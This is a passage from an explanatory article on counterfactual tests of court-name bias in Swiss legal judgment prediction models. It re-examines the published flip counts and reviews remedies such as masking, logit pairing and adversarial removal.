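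The totals fit this explanation too. The model approved 5 of the 23 Italian baselines. With 13 substitutions per case, those five would give 65 approvals if no prediction changed. The thesis reports approvals in 16.67% of the 312 substitutions, which is 52. That is 13 fewer, the number of substitutions for one case.

The published figures could result from a single flipped case, though they don't rule out more. If only one case flipped, the Italian trend towards dismissal is almost no evidence about Italian courts. The model might have relied on the insurance court's name in that case, or the case might have been so close to the threshold that almost any edit would have flipped it.

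The German and French flips may be similarly concentrated. The German model made 12 flips to dismissal and 9 to approval, and as few as three cases could account for all of them. The French model made 6 flips to dismissal and 26 to approval, and as few as four cases could account for those. This assumes that the two Geneva names were each inserted under two spellings, as their higher number of comparisons suggests. Since every court name is inserted into nearly the same set of cases, one appeal just below the threshold can make almost every court seem to favour approval.

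#### Significance tests and calibration

Baumgartner tested whether each court's average shifts differed significantly from zero, and treats 32 of the 38 names as having a significant influence. However, she ran these t-tests after separating the rises from the falls. An average of rises is always above zero. If the shifts are normal noise, it is about 1.32 times the standard deviation of the rises, so five of them typically give

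$$t = 1.32 \times \sqrt{5} \approx 3.0$$

The 0.05 level requires only 2.78. A court name with no effect would therefore usually pass the test with five or more rises.

The size of the average shifts is also doubtful, because the thesis's code fits the temperature to the model's own predictions, but this does not affect the flips.

The flip rates have a different problem, which is that the test cases were unusually easy for this model. It scored a macro-F1 of 85.9 on the German altered texts and 88.9 on the French ones, compared with averages of 68.5 and 70.2 on the full test set. Baumgartner takes the high scores as a sign that the model is robust to small changes. But she had favoured cases that the original model predicted correctly, so high scores were likely whether or not the model was robust.

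The balance between the two directions may also be different for ordinary appeals, because about half of the selected appeals had succeeded, compared with about 20% in the full test set of Niklaus and colleagues.

### Opposite results on the same cases

The single-language models in the two studies can be compared fairly directly. The table's rates for the thesis are based on the full number of substitutions in each language. This is more reliable than adding up the thesis's totals for individual courts, because with the full number the flip counts exactly match the shares of approvals that the thesis reports before and after the substitutions.

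| Language | Baumgartner: to dismissal | Baumgartner: to approval | Santosh and colleagues: to dismissal | Santosh and colleagues: to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3.4% | 2.6% | 2.28% | 0.43% |
| French | 1.5% | 6.6% | 3.84% | 1.02% |
| Italian | 4.2% | 0% | 0.12% | 1.20% |

The thesis and the paper agree on the direction of the flips only in German. In French, the thesis has 26 flips to approval and 6 to dismissal, while the paper has 4 to approval and 15 to dismissal. If every flip were independent, the push towards approval in the thesis would be significant under an exact McNemar test ($p \approx 0.0005$), as would the push towards dismissal in the paper ($p \approx 0.02$). But the flips are not independent, because the same case appears under 17 court names. If the thesis's French flips came from two cases in each direction, there would be no evidence of a push either way.

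Baumgartner combined the blocks of text with a BiLSTM, a network that reads a sequence forwards and backwards, while Santosh and colleagues used a small transformer, the type of network that BERT is built on. Their learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step, was 0.00001, a third of hers. In German and French, the two designs were about equally accurate on the full test set. In Italian, the newer model scored 67.8, while the older design had averaged 57.1.

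Chance may have contributed to the reversal. A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the order of the cases. Baumgartner used a single seed, chosen because it had given the best results in the earlier work. When Niklaus and colleagues trained the older design with several seeds, its Italian macro-F1 had a standard deviation of 6.1 points. Santosh and colleagues do not report how their court results vary between seeds.

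The choice of seed can matter a lot on this task. In *Analyzing Bias in Swiss Federal Supreme Court Judgments*, Wehnert, Ertas and De Luca (2024) trained a larger legal language model on summaries of the same Swiss cases with three different seeds, and its accuracy ranged from 70% to 80%. Their precision and recall figures imply that the model predicted approval for about 38% of the test cases with one seed and about 23% with another. A difference that large moves many cases across the threshold, so it also changes which cases a court name can flip and in which direction.

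The two court studies differed in design, learning rate and possibly seed, so we can't tell which of these caused the reversal. But the cases and court names were the same, so the direction of the effect depended on the trained model. Each model may still have relied on court names in its own way. A developer who retrains a model would therefore have to repeat the test, even if the training data and accuracy stay the same.

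A tester can call a court effect stable only if it appears in several models trained with different seeds. If an effect's direction were random, six models would all agree with a probability of 1 in 32. The 2024 paper has six models per language, but they differ in their training data or starting model as well as in their random choices, and the paper does not break the results down by court. It therefore can't show whether, for example, the name of the Lucerne court has the same effect in all six.

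Santosh and colleagues go further and conclude that the models learn spurious correlations between courts and outcomes. To support this, they could have compared each court's effect with its success rate in the training data. If a model had learned such correlations, the names of courts whose appeals often succeed should raise its confidence in approval. In the thesis, the three Geneva names together caused 8 flips to approval and none to dismissal, and the five Vaud names caused 6 to approval and 2 to dismissal. This matches the higher success rate of appeals from Geneva in the test years, but the same few undecided cases probably account for most of these flips.

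### Later work and a possible placebo

No replication of Lower Court Insertion seems to have appeared since the 2024 paper. Wehnert and colleagues presented a study of the same Swiss dataset four months later, but they did not swap court names. They translated words marked "dispreferred" in an existing list of demographic terms and counted how often they occur in approved and dismissed cases. The French word "victime", for example, occurred in dismissed cases 80% of the time, although dismissals make up 76% of the training data. Such counts can suggest which words to test, but they don't show whether a model relies on them.

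The published altered texts could provide the placebo that both court studies lack. According to ninabaum's description of the data, each row contains the case number, the full altered text and the inserted court name, so a tester could find pairs in which the same case has the same court spelled two ways.

The German set has two spellings of the Bern High Court, which gives up to 27 such pairs. The French set has at least two names for the Geneva court. The Italian set may be the most useful. Judging by the flip counts, it seems to have three spellings of one Ticino court and four of another, which would give nine pairs per case.

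The dataset does not include predictions, so a tester would need to run a trained model on these texts. The tester would then compare how much the predictions typically differ between two spellings of one court and between two courts. If the two differences are about the same size, the model is probably reacting to the wording rather than to the court. The German pairs are the least suitable, because the stray "beim" in one of the two Bern spellings could make the effect of spelling look larger than it is.

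## What an unbiased model should show

Santosh and colleagues hold that the lower court should not affect an ideally unbiased model's predicted probability, so they treat scores closer to zero as better. A tester still has to decide which measure must be close to zero, and how close. The requirement also applies only if the court is irrelevant, which depends on what the model is for.

### Three strengths of the standard

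The strictest version demands the same output for every case under every court name:

$$p_{i,c} = p_{i,c'} \quad \text{for every case } i \text{ and all courts } c \text{ and } c'$$

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a general form of this property counterfactual invariance. One weaker version requires only that no court's name has an effect on average. Another requires that court swaps flip no more labels than the noise floor. A model that meets the strict version also meets both weaker ones, but a model can meet both weaker ones and still fail the strict one.

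The invented models below illustrate this. Each model gives four appeals a probability of approval, first with the name of a Zurich court and then with the name of a Schwyz court. The noise floor is zero.

| Model | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Average effect | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the name | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Always favours Schwyz | 0.20 → 0.28 | 0.30 → 0.38 | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.80 → 0.88 | +0.08 | 0 |
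| Reverses close cases | 0.45 → 0.55 | 0.55 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.60 | 0.60 → 0.40 | 0 | 4 |
| Shifts clear cases both ways | 0.20 → 0.40 | 0.30 → 0.10 | 0.70 → 0.90 | 0.80 → 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The last model passes both weaker tests even though the name shifts its prediction for every appeal by 20 percentage points. Kusner and colleagues object to average standards because a zero average would allow a system to discriminate strongly against half the people it judges, as long as it favoured the other half equally.

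A real classifier is unlikely to meet the strict version exactly, because any change of wording moves the output a little. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* therefore allows a tolerance $\epsilon$ and requires $|f(x)-f(x')| \le \epsilon$ for every text $x$ and every altered version $x'$. The tester should choose the tolerance before seeing the results, for instance the largest change that would not affect anyone's decision.

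A court's name passes only if the whole confidence interval for its effect lies within the tolerance, so an effect that is not statistically significant can still fail. Suppose the tolerance is 2 percentage points in either direction, and the estimated effect is +0.5 points with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to +4. The true effect could be zero or twice the tolerance, so the tester can't declare a pass. The Swiss test is usually too small to give an interval that fits within this tolerance. If the effects of one court's name have a standard deviation of 5 points over 22 cases, the interval extends 2.2 points either side of the estimate, so the court would fail even with an estimated effect of zero.

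### Deciding and forecasting

The argument for ignoring the court is strongest when a system decides appeals or advises the judges who do. In FairLex, Chalkidis and colleagues argue that equality under the law requires legal tools to be approximately insensitive to certain attributes, including the region of the court. An appellant is challenging one particular decision and cannot answer for how the court handled other people's cases, so a court's good record is not a reason to give that decision the benefit of the doubt.

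A lawyer who wants to know whether an appeal is worth the cost has a different interest. Suppose that appeals from court A succeed 30% of the time and appeals from court B 15%, on facts that read alike, and that each court supplies half the cases. A forecaster who ignores the court gives every appeal a 22.5% chance. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), measures the cost:

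$$0.225 \times 0.775 = 0.1744 \qquad \frac{0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.15 \times 0.85}{2} = 0.1688$$

Lower is better, so using the court improves the forecasts by about 3%. It doesn't improve the predicted labels here, because 30% and 15% are both below 50% and the prediction is dismissal either way.

The court matters more in close cases. If the court shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every case, an appeal evenly balanced on its facts has a 61% chance of success when it comes from court A and a 39% chance when it comes from court B. On such appeals, a forecaster who knows the court predicts the outcome correctly 61% of the time instead of 50%.

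The Swiss figures suggest a much smaller gain. If equal numbers of cases came from Geneva, where 21.8% succeed, and Vaud, where 17.0% do, knowing the canton would improve the Brier score by less than 0.4%. Individual courts within a canton could differ more than the cantons do.

The gain may also disappear if the courts change. Veitch and colleagues tested this with Amazon reviews, training models to predict whether readers had found a review helpful. They arranged the data so that only 30% of positive reviews were helpful. When they tested an ordinary model on data where 80% were, it did worse than chance. Success rates for courts are unlikely to reverse so sharply, but they could drift as judges retire or as the Supreme Court corrects a local practice.

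A more serious difficulty is that forecasts can influence decisions. Niklaus and colleagues suggest that lawyers could use such models to prepare arguments, and that judges and clerks could use them to prioritise cases. If clerks read the most promising appeals first, people appealing from court B would wait longer because earlier appeals from that court had failed. The Supreme Court may also have been too deferential to court B in the past. An accurate forecast would then reproduce that deference, which is useful to a lawyer preparing a case but harmful if a judge takes the forecast as advice.

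In a model meant only to forecast outcomes, the effect of each court's name should match the difference in success rates between similar cases from different courts. If comparable appeals from Geneva have 1.36 times the odds of success of those from Vaud, changing the name from Vaud to Geneva should multiply the predicted odds by 1.36. If the change triples the predicted odds, the name's effect is too large.

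### Swaps that should change the answer

Even a decision system shouldn't always give the same answer after a court name is swapped. Suppose an appellant argues that the Zurich court had no jurisdiction because the case belonged in Schwyz. Replacing the Zurich court's name with the Schwyz court's removes the ground of appeal, so a model that correctly accounted for jurisdiction would change its prediction.

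A court's name may indicate the field of law, which canton's procedural or tax law applies or, if the court tries only serious crimes, how severe the case is. If the facts section doesn't state this information elsewhere, a model that ignores the name loses it. Developers could avoid this by supplying the field of law and the applicable law separately.

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* calls such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. In its example, a classifier for toxic comments should not give "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" the same score, because the first is more likely to be an insult. The researchers trained one model to give nearly equal scores to swapped texts and compared its errors with those of an ordinary model. Among toxic comments that mentioned an identity group, the new model missed 83 that the ordinary one caught, and in 27 of those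 the swap should have changed the label. It caught 20 that the ordinary one missed, none of which were asymmetric. Training the model to score texts equally when the swap should change the label therefore accounted for up to a third of the new errors.

Court tests need a rule for excluding such pairs. Bellibatlu and colleagues list in advance the combinations of patient attribute and medical task where a difference could be clinically defensible, and exclude them from claims of bias. A lawyer could do the same for each combination of appeal and inserted court, and should do it before anyone runs the model, because it is tempting to find a legal justification for an awkward result afterwards.

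### What a swap identifies

Swapping the court's name measures the direct effect of those words on the model's prediction. It doesn't show what the model would have predicted if another court had heard the case. That court might have questioned different witnesses or reasoned differently, and the Supreme Court would then have summarised a different decision in its facts section.

Write $X$ for the actual facts section, $X_{c'}$ for the same text with the name of court $c'$ inserted, and $X(c')$ for the facts section that would exist if court $c'$ had heard the dispute. If $f$ is the predicted probability of approval, then

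$$f(X(c')) - f(X) = \big[f(X_{c'}) - f(X)\big] + \big[f(X(c')) - f(X_{c'})\big]$$

The left side is the total effect of sending the dispute to another court. The first bracket is what Lower Court Insertion measures, and the second is the effect of everything else in the record that would differ. The two brackets can have opposite signs. If the new name raises the probability by 3 points but the different record would lower it by 5, the total effect is −2 points, while the test result is +3.

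Kusner and colleagues define counterfactual fairness in terms of an attribute's total effect. To compute it, a researcher estimates the unobserved background of the case from the actual record, changes the attribute, and works out everything that would follow from the change. For a court case, the last step would mean writing a new lower-court decision and a new facts section. Veitch and colleagues also define invariance using such rewritten texts, and treat simple word swaps as a way to produce some of them.

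The researcher also has to decide what "another court" means. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that any judgement of counterfactual fairness depends on which alternative worlds are considered. The Schwyz judges might hear the Zurich dispute under Zurich's procedural rules, or the whole dispute might take place in Schwyz. Data can't settle this choice, because many causal models fit the same observations but differ on what would have happened to an individual.

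Anderson and colleagues tried to get closer to the total effect using tables of data about patients and criminal defendants. They changed each person's recorded race and asked a language model to adjust any other entries that depended on it. They then discarded the 32% of altered patient records and 23% of altered defendant records that violated causal relations estimated from the data. Those records had only six or seven entries each, whereas a facts section has hundreds of words, and nobody has a list of the causal relations among them.

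Swapping only the court name is a narrow but useful test. If the model's output changes when every other word stays the same, the model is relying on the name, regardless of the other causal relationships involved. But a model can pass this test and still treat appeals differently depending on where they come from.

### Masking the name

The easiest way to pass the test is to replace every court's name with "Vorinstanz" (the court below) before the text reaches the model. All the altered texts then become identical, so every effect is exactly zero. Kusner and colleagues call this general approach fairness through unawareness, and show its limits with data on 21,790 American law students. They predicted first-year grades from earlier grades and entrance exam scores. A model that also used race and sex had an average error (root mean square) of 0.873. Dropping race and sex raised the error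 to 0.894, but simulated changes of race still altered the predictions, because the exam scores and earlier grades depended partly on race. The simulation assumed that the researchers' causal model was correct. Two versions designed to be counterfactually fair had errors of 0.918 and 0.929.

Swiss facts sections contain many proxies for the court, such as the names of district courts and local authorities. Sometimes the language alone is enough to suggest the canton. In the dataset of Niklaus and colleagues, about 95% of the Italian cases with a known canton come from Ticino. A model trained only on Italian cases learns little from that, because nearly all its cases share the same origin, but a model trained on all three languages could treat Italian text as a sign of Ticino.

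A tester can check how much information remains after masking by training a second classifier to name the canton from the masked text. Among French cases with a known canton, always answering "Geneva" would be right 37% of the time, so a much higher score would mean that proxies remain, but it wouldn't show that the judgment model uses them. To test that, the tester has to change the linked mentions together. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (Lohia, 2022) extends word swaps to several words at once for a similar reason and reports a clear improvement over single-word methods.

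Masking can also miss some names. The toxicity researchers replaced a list of identity words with a single placeholder. The resulting model gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.61, and gave the same score when "straight", "Jewish" or "Muslim" replaced "gay". But "Some people are Christian" got 0.16, because "Christian" was not on the list. Similarly, a list of courts that omits one spelling would leave that spelling unmasked.

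#### What masking costs in accuracy

In *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019) trained models to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states, had found a violation. They then used an automatic tool to replace each name it recognised with a label such as LOCATION, and retrained the models on the masked facts. The macro-F1 of their best model, a version of BERT that processes long texts in pieces, fell from 82.0 to 80.1, while that of an older type of network fell only from 80.5 to 80.2. The larger drop is probably real, since the BERT scores varied by only about one point between training runs, and the researchers take it as a hint of bias.

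But a small drop after retraining doesn't show that the original model made little use of names, because the retrained model may have found substitutes. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports an example from the same data. More than a third of the training cases were complaints that the court had rejected as inadmissible, which the dataset counted as "no violation". The facts sections in these cases came earlier in the document, so their paragraph numbers were lower, and the model learned to use the numbers. It scored 81.2 on the normal test cases and 51.2 when the researchers deleted the paragraph numbers. After retraining without the numbers, it scored 82.7.

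So the model had relied heavily on a cue that it could lose without becoming less accurate. A study that masks court names should therefore also run the original model on the masked texts. Some of the resulting drop in accuracy may come from unfamiliar placeholders, though this risk is smaller with "Vorinstanz".

### Training for invariance

Instead of hiding the names, developers can train a model to disregard them. The simplest method is to add copies of the training cases with other court names and the same outcome. A more direct one, called logit pairing, adds a penalty whenever the log-odds $g$ differ between a text $x$ and its altered version $x'$:

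$$\text{training loss} = \sum_x J(x) + \lambda \sum_x |g(x) - g(x')|$$

Here $J$ is the ordinary prediction error and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* compares these methods on toxic comments. The researchers used 35 identity words in training and held out 12 others for testing. The table gives the average change in the toxicity score when they swapped identity words in short, harmless comments.

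| Method | Words used in training | Words kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Masking | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Added copies with swapped words | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| Logit pairing, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.002 | 0.076 |

With the heavier penalty, the gap shrank by 99% for the trained words and by 16% for the others. The model had mostly learned to ignore the trained words, so a test that used only those words would have made it look almost perfectly fair. Adding swapped copies hardly helped even with the trained words, and on a set of artificial harmless sentences it increased the gap from 0.180 to 0.226.

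None of the methods made the models noticeably worse at ranking toxic comments above harmless ones. But at the usual threshold of 0.5, the models with smaller gaps missed more of the toxic comments that mentioned identity groups.

A developer who trains on swapped court names should likewise keep some courts back for the test. Generalisation may be easier with courts than with identity words, since most German-language court names combine one of a few court types with a canton. A model that passes with unseen names could still rely on proxies, because the swapped copies do not train it to ignore other place names in the text.

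#### Using ordinary cases instead of swaps

Veitch and colleagues work out what pattern an invariant model should show on ordinary data, without swapped texts, and penalise departures from it. The pattern depends on whether the text causes the outcome or the outcome causes the text. If the facts lead to the ruling, and courts and outcomes are linked only through a common cause, the predicted probabilities should have the same distribution for every court. If the ruling shapes the facts, the distributions should match across courts among approved appeals and, separately, among dismissed ones.

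The choice of penalty affects how often swaps change a model's predictions. One experiment altered common words in reviews, such as "the", so that the alterations were related to the star rating. The rating influences the text here, because reviewers write to explain their rating. With the penalty that fits this direction, swapping the altered words flipped 1.4% of predictions, compared with 2.8% at best under the other penalty. On real reviews where the product category influenced the text, the wrong penalty made a model more sensitive to swaps than ordinary training did.

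Swiss judgments don't fit clearly into either type, because the facts of a dispute influence the ruling, but the ruling can also influence how the court words the facts. Neither penalty is therefore clearly right. Both could also remove too much information, because courts deal with different kinds of disputes. For example, social law makes up 22% of the German cases and 13% of the French ones. An invariant model may properly give an insurance court's appeals different probabilities from a criminal court's. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method is too strict when the legitimate content of the texts differs between groups.

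### Adversarial removal

Adversarial removal trains a second classifier to predict the unwanted attribute from the main model's internal summary of the text. It also trains the main model to produce summaries that make this prediction harder but remain useful for predicting the outcome. In principle, this can remove proxies that nobody has listed.

Santosh, Xu and their co-authors used it on the human rights cases to remove the identity of the state the complaint was against. In a separate version, they also removed the length of the text and a list of words a legal expert had judged irrelevant. They measured accuracy, and also how closely the paragraphs that most influenced the model matched those a legal expert had marked as relevant. Choosing paragraphs at random would score 28% on this match in the first task below and 37% in the others. All three versions in the table omit paragraph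 numbers.

| Task | F1, nothing removed | F1, state removed | F1, all removed | Match, nothing removed | Match, state removed | Match, all removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 82.7 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 31.5% | 33.4% | 34.5% |
| Which articles the complaint invoked | 66.9 | 66.6 | 66.8 | 41.5% | 42.4% | 44.8% |
| Which articles the state violated | 58.4 | 56.4 | 58.1 | 41.9% | 43.6% | 46.0% |
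| The same, given the articles invoked | 67.3 | 66.9 | 69.3 | 41.9% | 43.2% | 44.9% |

Removing the state lowered F1 by 0.3 to 2.0 points and improved the match by one or two points. The match scores are based on only 50 annotated cases per task and have standard errors of about 3 points, so the effect of removing the state alone is uncertain. Removing everything improved the match more, and that improvement was statistically significant in the first three tasks. Part of the drop in F1 may come from losing relevant information, since the researchers note that some problems, such as prison overcrowding, are specific to particular states.

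The models' focus was still far from the expert's, and the researchers suspect that it had partly moved to other irrelevant cues. A better match with the expert also doesn't prove that the model had stopped using the state. Swapping state names would have tested their direct effect, and training a new classifier to predict the state from the model's internal summary would have shown whether it was still recoverable. The classifier used during training isn't enough for this, because a stronger one might recover the state even if that one can't.

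Results on the Swiss data are less encouraging. In FairLex, Chalkidis and colleagues compared adversarial removal with three training methods that aim for similar performance across groups, which were defined by attributes that included the region of a Swiss case. No method consistently reduced the differences in accuracy between groups. Reducing those differences is a different goal from invariance, so a method could fail at it and still reduce the effect of a court's name. Santosh and colleagues suggest trying the same methods against the court bias in the Swiss models but don't test them.

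A newer approach corrects a trained model while it runs, without retraining it. Anderson and colleagues compared a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) for pairs of records that differed in race, and used the difference to shift the activations away from race. When the pairs differed only in race, the correction usually reduced the average effect of race by 9 to 15 percentage points, and accuracy fell by as much as 5.5 points. When a language model had also adjusted related entries in the records, the reduction was 2 to 9 points and accuracy fell by at most 2. In one of the eight combinations they tried, the correction increased the effect of race by 16.5 points.
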